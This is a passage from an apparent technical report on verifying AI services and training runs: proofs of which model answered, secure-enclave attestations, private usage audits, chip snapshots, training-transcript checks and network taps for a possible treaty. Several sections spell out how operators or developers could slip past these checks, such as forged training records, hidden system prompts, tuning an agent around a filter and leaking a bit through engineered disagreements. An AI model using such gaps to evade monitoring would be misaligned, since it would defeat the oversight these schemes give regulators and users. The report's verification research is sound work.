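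| Share of bad work the guarantee covers | Checks per pool | Total checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 105 | 315 |
| 30% or more | 205 | 615 |
| 20% or more | 327 | 981 |
| 10% or more | 691 | 2,073 |

If someone outside the company supplies the random choice, Song accepts 153 checks in total at the 50% threshold, with a weaker target of about one in a million. Letting an inspector pick the sample therefore at least halves the provider's work.

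FlashProve-Next still requires a lot of computation. With those 153 checks, it took 450 seconds of processor time to produce a proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, though an ordinary processor can check a proof of that size in about 10 milliseconds. Song has also not yet proved that the faster version of the system keeps secret data hidden. For now, FlashProve-Next suggests that the whole-number model may be avoidable, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can avoid it at scale.

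Other methods need less computation but more trust or access. TOPLOC fingerprints some of the values inside a running model, and a checker who also has the model can see whether they roughly match. Inspectors can also rerun the recorded work. Both methods require the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. A secure enclave avoids that problem, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

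### The right model can still be the wrong one to trust

A proof of identity is useful only if the customer knows something about the model it identifies. The evaluator has to record the commitment when testing the model, so customers can later compare it with the one in their proofs. Even then, a dangerous model will pass every check if the company serves it faithfully, and so will a safe model that has received harmful instructions.

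A customer needs the complete input to check a FlashProve proof, but many services add standing instructions that customers never see. Under FlashProve-Next, the provider would commit to these instructions along with the weights, so that a proof could cover them without revealing them.

Anthropic also suggests using proofs to support claims that work was done. A software company might say that an advanced model checked its code for flaws, but its users currently can't confirm that the model even ran. With FlashProve, the company could prove that a particular model spent at least a million tokens looking for a flaw in an update and didn't report one. At 110 tokens a second, this would take one H100 about two and a half hours. However, a limit of 1,024 tokens leaves little room for the code, and the proof wouldn't cover any attempts the company chose not to submit.

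The same gap affects a more ambitious use, in which regulators check that companies are using their chips to serve approved models instead of training more powerful ones. 孙 explains that proofs can show that certain replies came from an approved model, but can't rule out that training was happening at the same time. Song adds that a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but not which chips performed it. Gong et al. (July 2026) similarly point out that a valid proof over private weights does not show how much computing was done.

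## Checking user prompts and logs without exposing them

Proving which model replied does not keep the request private. To check a FlashProve proof, a customer has to give the complete request and reply to whoever does the checking, and the provider has already read both. Many requests contain private details about people's health, employers or legal disputes. Outsiders such as regulators still have reasons to ask how often people use a model to plan crimes, or whether the safety filter a company advertises really runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that monitoring requests exposes users, while inspecting a training run does not. The law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

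People often confuse three questions: whether a user can hide a prompt from the provider, whether the provider can prove which rules or filters it applied to the prompt, and whether an auditor can learn facts about many conversations without reading them. Solving one can make another harder. For example, a provider can't screen a prompt for misuse if it never sees it, and an auditor can't check conversations that the service has deleted.

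### Hiding a prompt from the company that answers it

Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, describe a way for a user's computer to hand the matrix multiplications, which make up most of a language model's work, to a server without revealing the prompt. (The system is not the same thing as Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick, although it can run Llama 4 models.)

The user needs the product Wx, where x is a list of numbers calculated from the prompt and W is a table of weights. The user's computer adds a random-looking mask m to x and sends only the sum to the server, which returns W(x + m). This equals Wx + Wm, so the user's computer subtracts Wm to get Wx.

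Calculating Wm directly takes as much work as calculating Wx, so the user would gain nothing. Maverick therefore builds each mask by mixing about 150 randomly chosen columns of a large public table. Someone multiplies that table by W once, in advance, and the user's computer gets Wm by mixing the matching columns of the result. For a weight table with 16,384 rows and columns, the user's share of the work takes 7 milliseconds, including a check that the server multiplied correctly, compared with 135 milliseconds to do the multiplication locally.

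The user's computer does the less demanding steps between multiplications, so the two machines have to exchange messages throughout the calculation. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, needs 257 exchanges for every token. Merbaum and colleagues measured a round trip of 10 milliseconds between a university network and a data centre. At that rate, the exchanges alone would take 2.6 seconds per token, or 11 minutes for a 250-token reply.

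They therefore tested the private mode inside a data centre, where a trusted graphics processor passed masked work to an untrusted one over a fast link. It produced 18 to 22 tokens a second on a model with 72 billion parameters, not counting the time to prepare the masks. A user at home would still have to send the prompt to the trusted processor and have some reason to trust it. Maverick also ran the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 for an ordinary laptop at 7 to 15 tokens a second, but in a mode where the server can read the prompt and the user can only verify which model replied.

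Both modes need public weights, because whoever prepares the tables has to multiply by those weights. Maverick is a research prototype, and even a finished version would not let users hide their prompts from Anthropic or OpenAI while using those companies' closed models.

### What a secure enclave signs

For closed models, the main alternative is a secure enclave. The user encrypts the prompt so that only a program inside the enclave can read it. As evidence, the user receives an *attestation*, a statement signed by the hardware. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* that the attestation contains a hash of the program and a hash of any data the program adds, such as the request and the reply. The company behind the platform, such as Intel or Amazon, certifies the signing key. The user hashes the published program, compares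 the result with the hash in the attestation and checks the signature.

Running a model in a hardware enclave takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the user has to trust more people. The company that controls the signing keys could sign a false attestation. Someone competent has to read the program, because a valid attestation doesn't show that the software keeps data private. The hardware also has to resist tampering, and researchers have published physical attacks on enclaves.

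Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which the company introduced in 2024, is the closest fielded system to a private AI service of this kind. It handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop:

1. Apple records a hash of every production version of the server software in a public log that it can add to but can't alter unnoticed.
2. Each server attests to the software it is running.
3. The user's device compares the attestation with the log and encrypts the request only for servers that match.
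4. The server answers and then deletes the request.
5. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, so that researchers can inspect it.

The log entry is a commitment to the software, and Apple opens it by publishing the software. For up to 90 days, devices may send private data to software that no outsider has examined. But if that software copied user data, Apple could not later publish a clean version in its place, because the hash would not match the log entry.

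The design also assumes that a skilled attacker might get physical access to a server and break some of its protections. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the routing information in each request does not identify the user. An attacker who took over one server could therefore read some of the requests that reached it, but could not direct a chosen person's requests there.

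Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, since it designs the chips, approves the software and certifies the servers. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple is extending the service to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel hardware. Attestation there depends on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so one dishonest vendor should not be able to fake it alone. Apple also records the machines in a public-style ledger that nobody can alter without detection, and said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

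Because the servers delete each request, Apple has no log of conversations for an auditor to examine later.

### Proving which rules applied

A chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, describes the system prompt as the main control product teams have and notes that vendors rarely publish it. Many companies also run filters, often separate models, that block harmful requests or replies.

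Some providers change the instructions without telling users. *AgentProv* (2026) reports on a scan of 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many model providers. Of these, 44% departed from the model's official format for conversations, and some added hidden system prompts. Harmless changes are hard to distinguish from serious ones by studying the replies. In one experiment, a system prompt consisting of a single space caused a statistical test to classify three of five models as different from the originals.

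Jin and colleagues have come closest to proving that a filter ran. The developer runs an open-source filter in an enclave, as part of a program that handles everything an AI agent receives and sends. The enclave hashes this program before the developer loads the agent's private instructions, so users can check the filter without seeing the instructions. An attestation then ties the filter to a particular request and reply. The researchers tested this on Amazon's enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and put a demonstration bot on the messaging service Telegram. When they altered the filter's code, the attestation, or the reply, the check failed every time.

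The enclave made responses 34% slower on average. Signing took a tenth of a second and checking took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19 cents an hour, which is about 18 times as much as a small ordinary server but still affordable for most developers.

A filter can run exactly as promised and still make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters in the experiment, caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. The guarantee also does not cover a developer who deliberately tunes an agent to get past the filter. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety.

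Another gap in their test was that Llama Guard ran outside the enclave, on a service reached through OpenRouter. The attestation could show that the program called this service, but users had to trust the service to run Llama Guard. That is a substantial assumption, given what *AgentProv* found on OpenRouter.

Song's FlashProve-Next needs no enclave. The provider commits to its system prompt along with the weights, and every proof checks the whole prompt against that commitment. A substituted prompt would therefore fail every time, even though the system checks only a sample of the model's calculations. A regulator could read the committed prompt once, and customers could then check that later replies used the same text. If the provider changed the prompt, it would have to publish a new commitment, which would reveal that something had changed but not what.

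The current version of FlashProve-Next doesn't cover filters that run as separate models, although a provider could commit to them separately. If a filter blocks a request before the main model runs, FlashProve-Next accepts an empty reply with a public code giving that reason, but the customer can't check that the filter actually blocked the request.

Other prototypes cover related rules. In *KNOX* (2026), an enclave derives a policy for an AI agent from the user's prompt and the relevant regulations, then signs hashes of the policy, prompt and regulations together so that nobody can swap in a more permissive policy later. *VeriRouter* (2026) lets others check a provider's choice of which model receives a prompt without seeing the router's private data. This adds 4.08 seconds if the provider chooses again at every turn of a conversation, or 0.11 seconds if it keeps the same model throughout.

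No large AI company has deployed a service that proves to users which system prompt or safety filter it applied. Apple's attestations partly do this because they cover all the code on a server, including any filter, but Apple offers them as evidence of privacy.

### Answers from data the auditor never sees

An auditor who wants to know about many conversations needs an answer calculated from data that nobody will hand over. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built an early system for this kind of problem, called ZKAudit. It deals with a model and its training data, not with chat logs:

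1. The model's owner publishes commitments to the training data and the finished weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights.
2. An outsider writes a question as a program that takes the data and weights as inputs.
3. The owner runs the program privately and publishes the answer, with a zero-knowledge proof that it came from the committed data and weights.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on versions of the image classifier MobileNet v2 and on a small recommender system trained on about 900,000 film ratings. One of their audits is for people who suspect that a platform is suppressing certain content. It estimates where an item ranks by comparing the recommender's score for it with the scores for a random sample of other items.

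| Audit | What the outsider learns | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, 600 samples | An item's rank, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| Censorship, 14,979 samples | An item's rank, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Copyright | Whether images in a training set of 1,020 resemble a copyright holder's work | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations would change with different inputs or settings | $8,456 |

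Both censorship margins hold with about 90% confidence, by the earlier formula for audit samples. The counterfactual audit takes so much more work because the owner has to prove two training runs.

The censorship audit covers only the committed model, so a platform could still bury a post after the model has ranked it. Using Twitter as their example, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor needs separate evidence that the input data are valid and that the platform prepared them correctly.

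The same steps could in principle be used to answer questions about conversations, such as what share of them a particular classifier marks as dangerous. No AI company has deployed such a system. Computing may not be the main obstacle, because at FlashProve's speed of 9.3 seconds per short request, one H100 could process a random sample of 14,979 short conversations in about 39 hours. But the proofs would also have to hide the conversations, which FlashProve's do not.

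Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation audits need or make them easier to organise. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that ZKAudit could become part of their own framework, ZKMLOps, and review several lighter methods. IMMACULATE, for example, generates proofs for a random sample of a service's requests and links the rest in a chain of hashes. This checks how the model ran but reveals nothing about what people used it for.

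Google has deployed a system that examines how people use AI, using enclaves instead of zero-knowledge proofs. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how it works in Recorder, a Pixel app that transcribes speech. The phone encrypts a transcript and specifies which programs may process it. A key service inside an enclave releases the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in enclaves. A small language model sorts the transcripts by topic, and another program counts the topics and adds random noise to the totals. Only the noisy totals reach Google. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical details.

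The code is public, so outsiders can check that it matches what the enclaves attest to. Lagzdin and Ramage say the guarantee is subject to known weaknesses in current enclaves. The guarantee also gives users more assurance about how their data is handled than it gives a regulator about the results. The system includes only people who have turned on a data-sharing setting, and Google receives the totals and decides which to publish.

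Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, can answer broader questions, but outsiders can check less of its work. Clio uses Claude to summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and shows analysts descriptions of the groups, leaving out very small ones. Analysts can therefore see that many people are asking about a subject without reading what any of them wrote. Clio can also reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, whereas ZKAudit requires a precise question in advance. Lagzdin and Ramage expect Google's system to add a private form of grouping.

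An outsider who reads a report based on Clio can't confirm which conversations the software analyzed, whether it ran as described, or whether Anthropic published everything important it found. The report may well be accurate, and it's useful for a company to look for misuse of its own product and publish what it finds. But readers have to trust the company's figures, as they do with most company statistics.

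### Conversations missing from the log

A commitment covers only the records put into it, so a provider that commits to a log of its conversations could improve its statistics by leaving out a troublesome customer's conversations.

Customers can check this because they can keep copies of their own conversations, though someone who used a model to plan a crime is unlikely to report a missing record. In Song's design, each turn of a conversation comes with a commitment that incorporates the previous one, so the provider can't remove a turn from the middle without detection. If the provider goes back to an earlier point and continues from there, the customer can detect it only if they kept the latest commitment. The chain covers one conversation and does not show how many others exist.

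Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, covering monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but counting them as ready assumes that the provider cooperates. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Even a complete log may not reveal what a user intended. A question about how a toxin affects the nerves can look the same whether it comes from a medical student or a poisoner. Users can also spread a project across many accounts, a threat Ansari includes in the analysis, or across several companies, each of which sees only a harmless fragment. People who run an open model on their own computer leave no log with any provider.

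The classifier that reads the log makes mistakes. Suppose an auditor receives a valid proof, which establishes only that Llama Guard 3 flagged 1,000 messages. If the classifier performs as it did in Jin and colleagues' test, about 590 of those messages would be unsafe and 410 harmless, and it would have missed about 500 other unsafe messages.

Publishing a statistic can still expose someone's private information, even with a zero-knowledge proof, because the proof hides everything except the answer. If 12 employees of a small firm asked a chatbot about depression in March and 11 did in April, after one person had left, colleagues might guess that the person who left was one of the 12. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues mention the extreme case, an audit program that outputs the training data.

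Google adds noise to its totals to prevent this, using differential privacy. Its published Recorder example uses ε = 1, so adding or removing one user's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. If each user adds at most one to a total, a common method of meeting this standard adds noise of no more than 3 in either direction 95% of the time. That noise barely changes the count for a topic that 10,000 people raised, but it makes a count of one hard to distinguish from zero. An auditor looking for a single dangerous user among millions will not find that person in such statistics, because the noise is meant to hide what any one person did.

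## Training records that treaty inspectors can check later

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would face a harder version of the auditor's problem. Each would want to see the other's records without handing over its own, and would worry most about records the other had left out. Researchers in nuclear arms control have already worked on a similar problem.

### A sealed map of nuclear sites

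American plans for disarming North Korea have called for an early, detailed list of its nuclear sites, weapons and materials. North Korea has reason to refuse, because the United States could use the list to choose targets if the talks collapsed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that the country commit to the whole list at once and reveal it one site at a time.

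The state first lays a grid over its map. For North Korea, a grid spaced at one minute of latitude and longitude (roughly a mile) has 151,200 points. Each point has its own place in a Merkle tree, where the state commits to either a description of the site there or a statement that the point is empty. The state publishes only the root, and can later open any single point by revealing 18 hashes.

Philippe and colleagues expected only 100 to 200 sites, so almost every entry would be a commitment that a place has no site. These empty entries matter because a Merkle root normally reveals nothing about records its owner left out. Here the state has committed to an answer for every place in the country, so hiding a site would require a false entry that a visit could disprove.

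Inspectors supply a random number that the state includes in each entry, which proves that it prepared the list after receiving the number. The state can also reveal each entry in stages. It might disclose a site's location and type first, and the number of warheads and the amount of plutonium only just before an inspection.

The timing of the commitment matters because disclosure is gradual. A state that declared one site a year without a commitment could decide each year what to admit, after learning what the other side already knew. It could add a site that satellites had found and leave out one that nobody had noticed. With the escrow, it has to decide about every site on the first day, before it knows which ones inspectors will suspect. Each inspection that matches the sealed list is some evidence that the rest of the list is accurate. The evidence is stronger if inspectors pick the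 sites at random, although North Korea might insist on starting with the ones already known.

If the United States suspected an unopened location, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether the list included a site there. The inspection could wait if the list included one; otherwise, inspectors would need to visit. This method depends on good intelligence because random checks would be nearly useless. If North Korea had marked five secret sites as empty, checking 1,000 random points would have only a 3% chance of finding one.

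The idea goes back to a 2005 report from the US National Academy of Sciences. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, applied it to warhead inventories, noting that most states were still reluctant to declare theirs. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describe a more detailed version in which every warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments recording each move or change of status. Zero-knowledge proofs show that each change follows the treaty. The system combines American and Russian hash functions and stays secure as long as either one does. The team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

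### Fingerprints taken on the chip

Inspectors can recognise a warhead store by visiting it, but they can't tell from a visit to a data centre whether the model being trained there is forbidden. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model, proposed a way to check afterwards. Rules on training might limit the computing power used in a run, ban certain data or cap a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. Shavit assumes that a developer might break such rules, but only if it could still appear to comply.

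The proposal works as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, or firmware, copies the model weights in the chip's memory and hashes them. It stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspectors trust. The developer keeps the copy.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run, containing the settings, the training data in order and periodic copies of the weights, called checkpoints. It gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript.
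3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that explains how the chip came to hold those weights.
5. The two sides check the transcript, and whether the run obeyed the rules, in a facility they both trust.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece containing millions or billions of numbers. Those numbers depend on the settings and all the training data so far, so a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same piece. A hash of the piece on one chip can therefore tie the developer to a particular training run.

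The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and their location varies between programs. It also has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit accepts that, until someone solves this, some chips would have to be exempt and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### The work of 232 inspectors

The number of chips to inspect follows from the sampling formula given earlier, with an allowance for chips that took no snapshot during the run. If a run lasts as long as one inspection period of T days, inspectors who want to catch it with probability p need to sample

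s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

chips per period. Here q is the share of all chips that took part in the run, and f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day. Shavit suggests one snapshot every ten days, so f = 0.1. Over 30 days, a chip has a 95% chance of taking at least one.

Shavit's example is a training run of about 10^25 operations on some of 10 million chips worldwide. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more operations than this has "high impact capabilities". Each chip performs 3 × 10^15 operations a second, three times as many as an Nvidia H100. Finishing the run in 30 days would take about 1,270 chips, or 0.0127% of the total. Allowing for missing snapshots, inspecting one chip has a 0.0121% chance of finding evidence. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors need to sample about 19,000 chips every 30 days, or 232,000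 a year.

Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, particularly if owners sent them to a central site. At that rate, the job would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The next table gives Shavit's figures for runs of other sizes on H100s, again for a 90% chance of detection. The two largest runs are projections from 2022.

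| Operations in the run | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 121 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 990 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 3,800 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 49,000 | 60 | 6,020 |

A run ten times as large needs about a tenth as many inspections, so a limit on only the largest runs would be much easier to enforce than one that also covered smaller runs. Faster chips increase the number of inspections needed, because a given run uses fewer chips. The worked example therefore requires three times as many inspections as the same run on H100s.

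A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, since each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. But several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so inspectors would have to sample from all their chips together. The calculation also covers only runs at least twice the limit. A snapshot from before the run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Inspectors can allow for this by setting their own threshold at half the legal limit.

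### Keeping every chip on the list

Random inspections can't find a chip that isn't on the inspectors' list, so Shavit's proposal relies on a register of chips, which serves the same purpose as the grid in the nuclear escrow. Inspectors can ask for any chip on the register, and the owner has to produce it.

The register would start at the factories that can make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, of which there were fewer than two dozen worldwide in 2023. A group of governments would monitor their production lines and follow each silicon wafer as other companies cut it up and packaged the chips. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Every finished chip would have a permanent identifier linked to its owner, who would report any sale or loss. Countries would also have to watch for new factories, for example by tracking sales of the machines that print circuits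 onto silicon.

A register started now would miss many existing chips. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Someone could also train a model on consumer chips, though less efficiently. Because of these untracked chips, inspectors could reliably detect only training runs above a certain size. That threshold may be rising, because new training methods make scattered chips more useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections.

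Ansari rates physical inspections as possible today and chip registers as achievable in the near term, but says on-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations, still needs research. Metering might take 18 months to four years to develop, and it might take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. By then, chipmaking may be less concentrated and harder to monitor.

### The true history or a plausible one

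The transcript contains much of what a developer most wants to keep secret. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer loads the transcript there, and the cluster confirms that it matches the hashes the inspectors already have. The cluster then reruns parts of the training and applies the tests both sides have agreed on, such as measuring the final model's score on a benchmark. The inspectors learn the results without seeing the data or the weights. Shavit expects the cluster to be difficult to maintain because it must be able to reproduce training from many different developers.

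Rerunning everything would take as much computing as the original training. It also wouldn't reproduce exactly the same weights, because small differences in how chips round numbers build up over time. Inspectors would therefore start from a checkpoint W_i, repeat the next k training steps and compare their result W′_(i+k) with the checkpoint the developer saved at that point. They accept the segment if

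‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

where the left side measures the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is an allowance for rounding.

This method comes from *proof-of-learning*, which researchers introduced in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a disputed model. Later work showed that dishonest trainers could forge records that passed the checks in early versions.

A treaty needs a stronger test than an ownership dispute does. The forger in an ownership dispute has at most the finished model and the training data, but not the order in which the developer used the data. A developer hiding a forbidden run knows exactly how the training went, and may be willing to spend more on a false transcript than it spent on the run. Shavit calls the missing test "proof-of-training-transcript". It would have to accept almost every true transcript, take little computation to run, and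 make a convincing false transcript too expensive to produce. Shavit left the problem open, and three years later Ansari still classed proofs of training as needing research.

Shavit suggests several partial protections:

- **Committing before training.** The developer commits to its settings and data at the start, and the chip's firmware records that commitment. At that point, the developer can't know what weights a later snapshot will catch, so it can't choose a false list of data to match them. This is the same advantage that the nuclear escrow gets from early commitment. It is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its training data as it goes.
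- **A known starting point.** Every run has to begin from weights that a public random-number generator produced from a short seed. Inspectors can then tell whether a supposedly new run really started from scratch.
- **Secret tests.** The developer has to commit to its transcript without knowing how inspectors will examine it. The IAEA also keeps some of its detection methods secret.

Some recent evidence counts against relying too much on secret tests. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, used 2,700 runs of small models (at most 500,000 parameters) to compare two ways of checking a scientist's training record: looking for unusual patterns in statistics recorded during training, and rerunning random segments. The statistics exposed some kinds of tampering, but some fabricated records looked no more unusual than honest ones under any statistical method the team tried, and only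 rerunning segments caught them. Large models may behave differently, but inspectors would be unwise to assume that they could spot a false transcript just by studying it.

In SciCheck, the scientist commits to the checkpoints at the end of each pass through the training data, and random values published afterwards determine which segments are rerun. Spot-checking each submission took less than 1.5 seconds. But the verifier first has to train a reference model, so the whole process took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model. Inspectors would struggle to do that much computation for the largest models.

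### A commitment at every step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a similar approach on much larger models. They wanted to help researchers prove what data they had used, for example that they had not trained a model on the answers to a test. Their software does the following at each training step:

1. It records commitments to the current weights, the next batch of data and the optimiser state (running figures that help determine how much each weight changes).
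2. After the step, it commits to the new weights and optimiser state.
3. It calculates a random value from these commitments and the earlier record, which gives the step a 1% chance of being selected for checking.
4. If the step is selected, the software repeats it and compares the results.
5. It signs the new entry and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can later remove or replace an entry unnoticed.

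Because hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, the software uses fixed random directions to combine the weights in each table into a smaller set of numbers, and hashes those. A change to only a few weights will almost certainly alter this fingerprint, but a change to many might not, so when the software repeats a step, it also compares one weight chosen at random. The formal guarantee is still weak for changes the fingerprint misses, because that weight may well be unaltered. In experiments on a model with 100 million parameters, however, the fingerprint detected every change tested, including changes designed to avoid it.

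Liu and Sharma ran the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. With 1% of steps checked, the system almost always detected when someone had added, removed or replaced as much data as earlier research suggests is enough to poison a model. A single dishonest step is much harder to catch because it has at most a 1% chance of being checked. There would have to be about 300 such steps for the chance of checking at least one to reach 95%.

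The checking software runs on the trainer's own machine. Its code is scrambled, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter it, copy its secrets or imitate it. That assumption may be good enough for the public leaderboard of research models that they built. Treaty inspectors could not safely assume the same of a government with skilled engineers and full control of the hardware.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that pays a cloud provider to adapt an existing model. The company publishes the starting model, the data and the full training instructions. The provider trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals and posts a Merkle root of them on a blockchain. A random value generated after the root is posted determines which intervals a committee will rerun, so the provider can't change the checkpoints after learning the choice.

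OVIG allows for rounding differences between the committee's chips and the provider's by comparing gradients, the calculated direction and size of the next change to each weight. Su and colleagues measured how much gradients differed between honest runs on ten types of graphics processor and used those measurements to set limits on acceptable differences. They tested the method on language models, an image classifier and an image generator. OVIG caught every attack they tried in the intervals it checked. It wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps in the main tests, and at most 1.1% when they reused limits from one dataset on another.

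Su and colleagues also estimated the cost of checking a million training steps on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, of which the provider was training only 25 million. They divided the run into 500 intervals of 2,000 steps and had a committee of five rerun 25 of the intervals. This added 14.3% to the computing needed for training. Saving checkpoints only at the ends of intervals took about 2,000 times less storage than saving one at every step.

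Checking 25 of 500 intervals gives a 93% chance of catching a provider that cheats in 50 of the 500, but only a 5% chance of catching one that cheats in a single interval. OVIG makes up for this by taking a deposit from the provider, which loses money if it fails a check. Su and colleagues calculate that a deposit of about $493 would make cheating unprofitable in their example. No deposit is likely to deter a government that believes a forbidden model would give it a military advantage.

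OVIG also does not keep data private in a dispute, because the committee needs the data and checkpoints to rerun the training. A treaty would have to move the rerun into something like Shavit's trusted cluster. OVIG does not cover attacks aimed directly at the optimiser state, whereas Training Witnesses commits to that state at every step.

| | SciCheck | Training Witnesses | OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|
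| Largest model tested | 500,000 parameters | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters, only some of them being trained |
| Who reruns the training | A second scientist | Software on the trainer's machine | A committee |
| What gets rerun | Random segments | 1% of steps | 5% of intervals in the main cost estimate |
| Extra computing or time | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | Up to 19% more time | 14.3% more computing |
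| Whom or what users must trust | The second scientist | The scrambled software | Most of the committee |

All three systems check a run that the trainer has declared. A developer could keep a perfect record of that run while training a forbidden model on other machines. Shavit's chip snapshots and register are meant to catch this, and inspectors might also find evidence in a data centre's network traffic. None of the three experiments included snapshots, a register or traffic analysis.

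Developers can start committing to their training records before a treaty exists. Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs now. This would cost little beyond storing the transcripts, although each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. If governments later agreed on limits, inspectors could check records that a company had fixed before it knew the rules, but the hashes wouldn't show that the company had no undisclosed models.

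## Network taps, sealed records and re-running the work

Shavit's inspectors would need chips that take trustworthy snapshots of their own memory, which many existing chips can't do. Cankaya proposes collecting the evidence from the cables instead in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in June 2026. Inspectors could add equipment to existing data centres that would record a hash of everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. A developer could leave things out of its own log, but it would not choose what goes into this record.

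Cankaya has in mind an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China. It might require governments to report new models, allow only approved models to run, and ban uses such as fraud or help with biological weapons. Each government would inspect the other's data centres. A data centre's operator might want to break the rules, and the inspectors might want to steal its models, so the design has to protect each side from the other.

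### From the cable to a verdict

The procedure for a single request runs as follows:

1. A user's request enters the data centre and the reply leaves. A splitter on the cable copies all the traffic to a network tap that the inspectors supplied.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without working out what they contain, and sends the signed hashes to the inspectors.
3. A second splitter gives the operator a copy of whatever the tap sends. The operator hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent only the correct hashes.
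4. The operator keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each stretch of hashes contains.
5. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator puts the matching data, the model and its settings into an air-gapped audit room, which sits inside the data centre and has no outside connection except a few controlled one-way links.
6. Computers belonging to each side, and to a third party, separately check the data against the hashes, run the model again and apply the treaty's rules.
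7. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides see it.

The operator is committed as soon as the inspectors receive the hashes. If it can't produce data that match a chosen hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the model gives a different reply when rerun, either the operator described the work falsely or something malfunctioned, and the two sides have to investigate. If the computers in the audit room produce different results from each other, no verdict leaves the room and the mismatch triggers an investigation.

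*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) described the tap itself two months earlier. The later draft leaves open how much traffic each hash should cover. That choice affects privacy, because anyone who has a bare hash of a short, predictable stretch of traffic can guess the contents and hash each guess to see if it matches.

Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty would trust, and Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip without adding any circuitry, which makes the change almost impossible to find. In Cankaya's design, each government therefore trusts only its own computers, and the parts both must inspect contain no electronics. A simple splitter, for example,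 is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

Even a correct hash could carry a secret if the inspectors' device varied the timing or colour of its light. The operator therefore receives each outgoing signal and resends it with its own equipment and timing. Another splitter returns a copy to the inspectors' device, which checks that the operator passed on the right message. The inspectors' computer in the audit room could still leak one bit of information by deliberately causing a disagreement, because the inspectors would see that no verdict came out. Cankaya proposes a limit on such faults, agreed in advance, beyond which the operator could demand an investigation.

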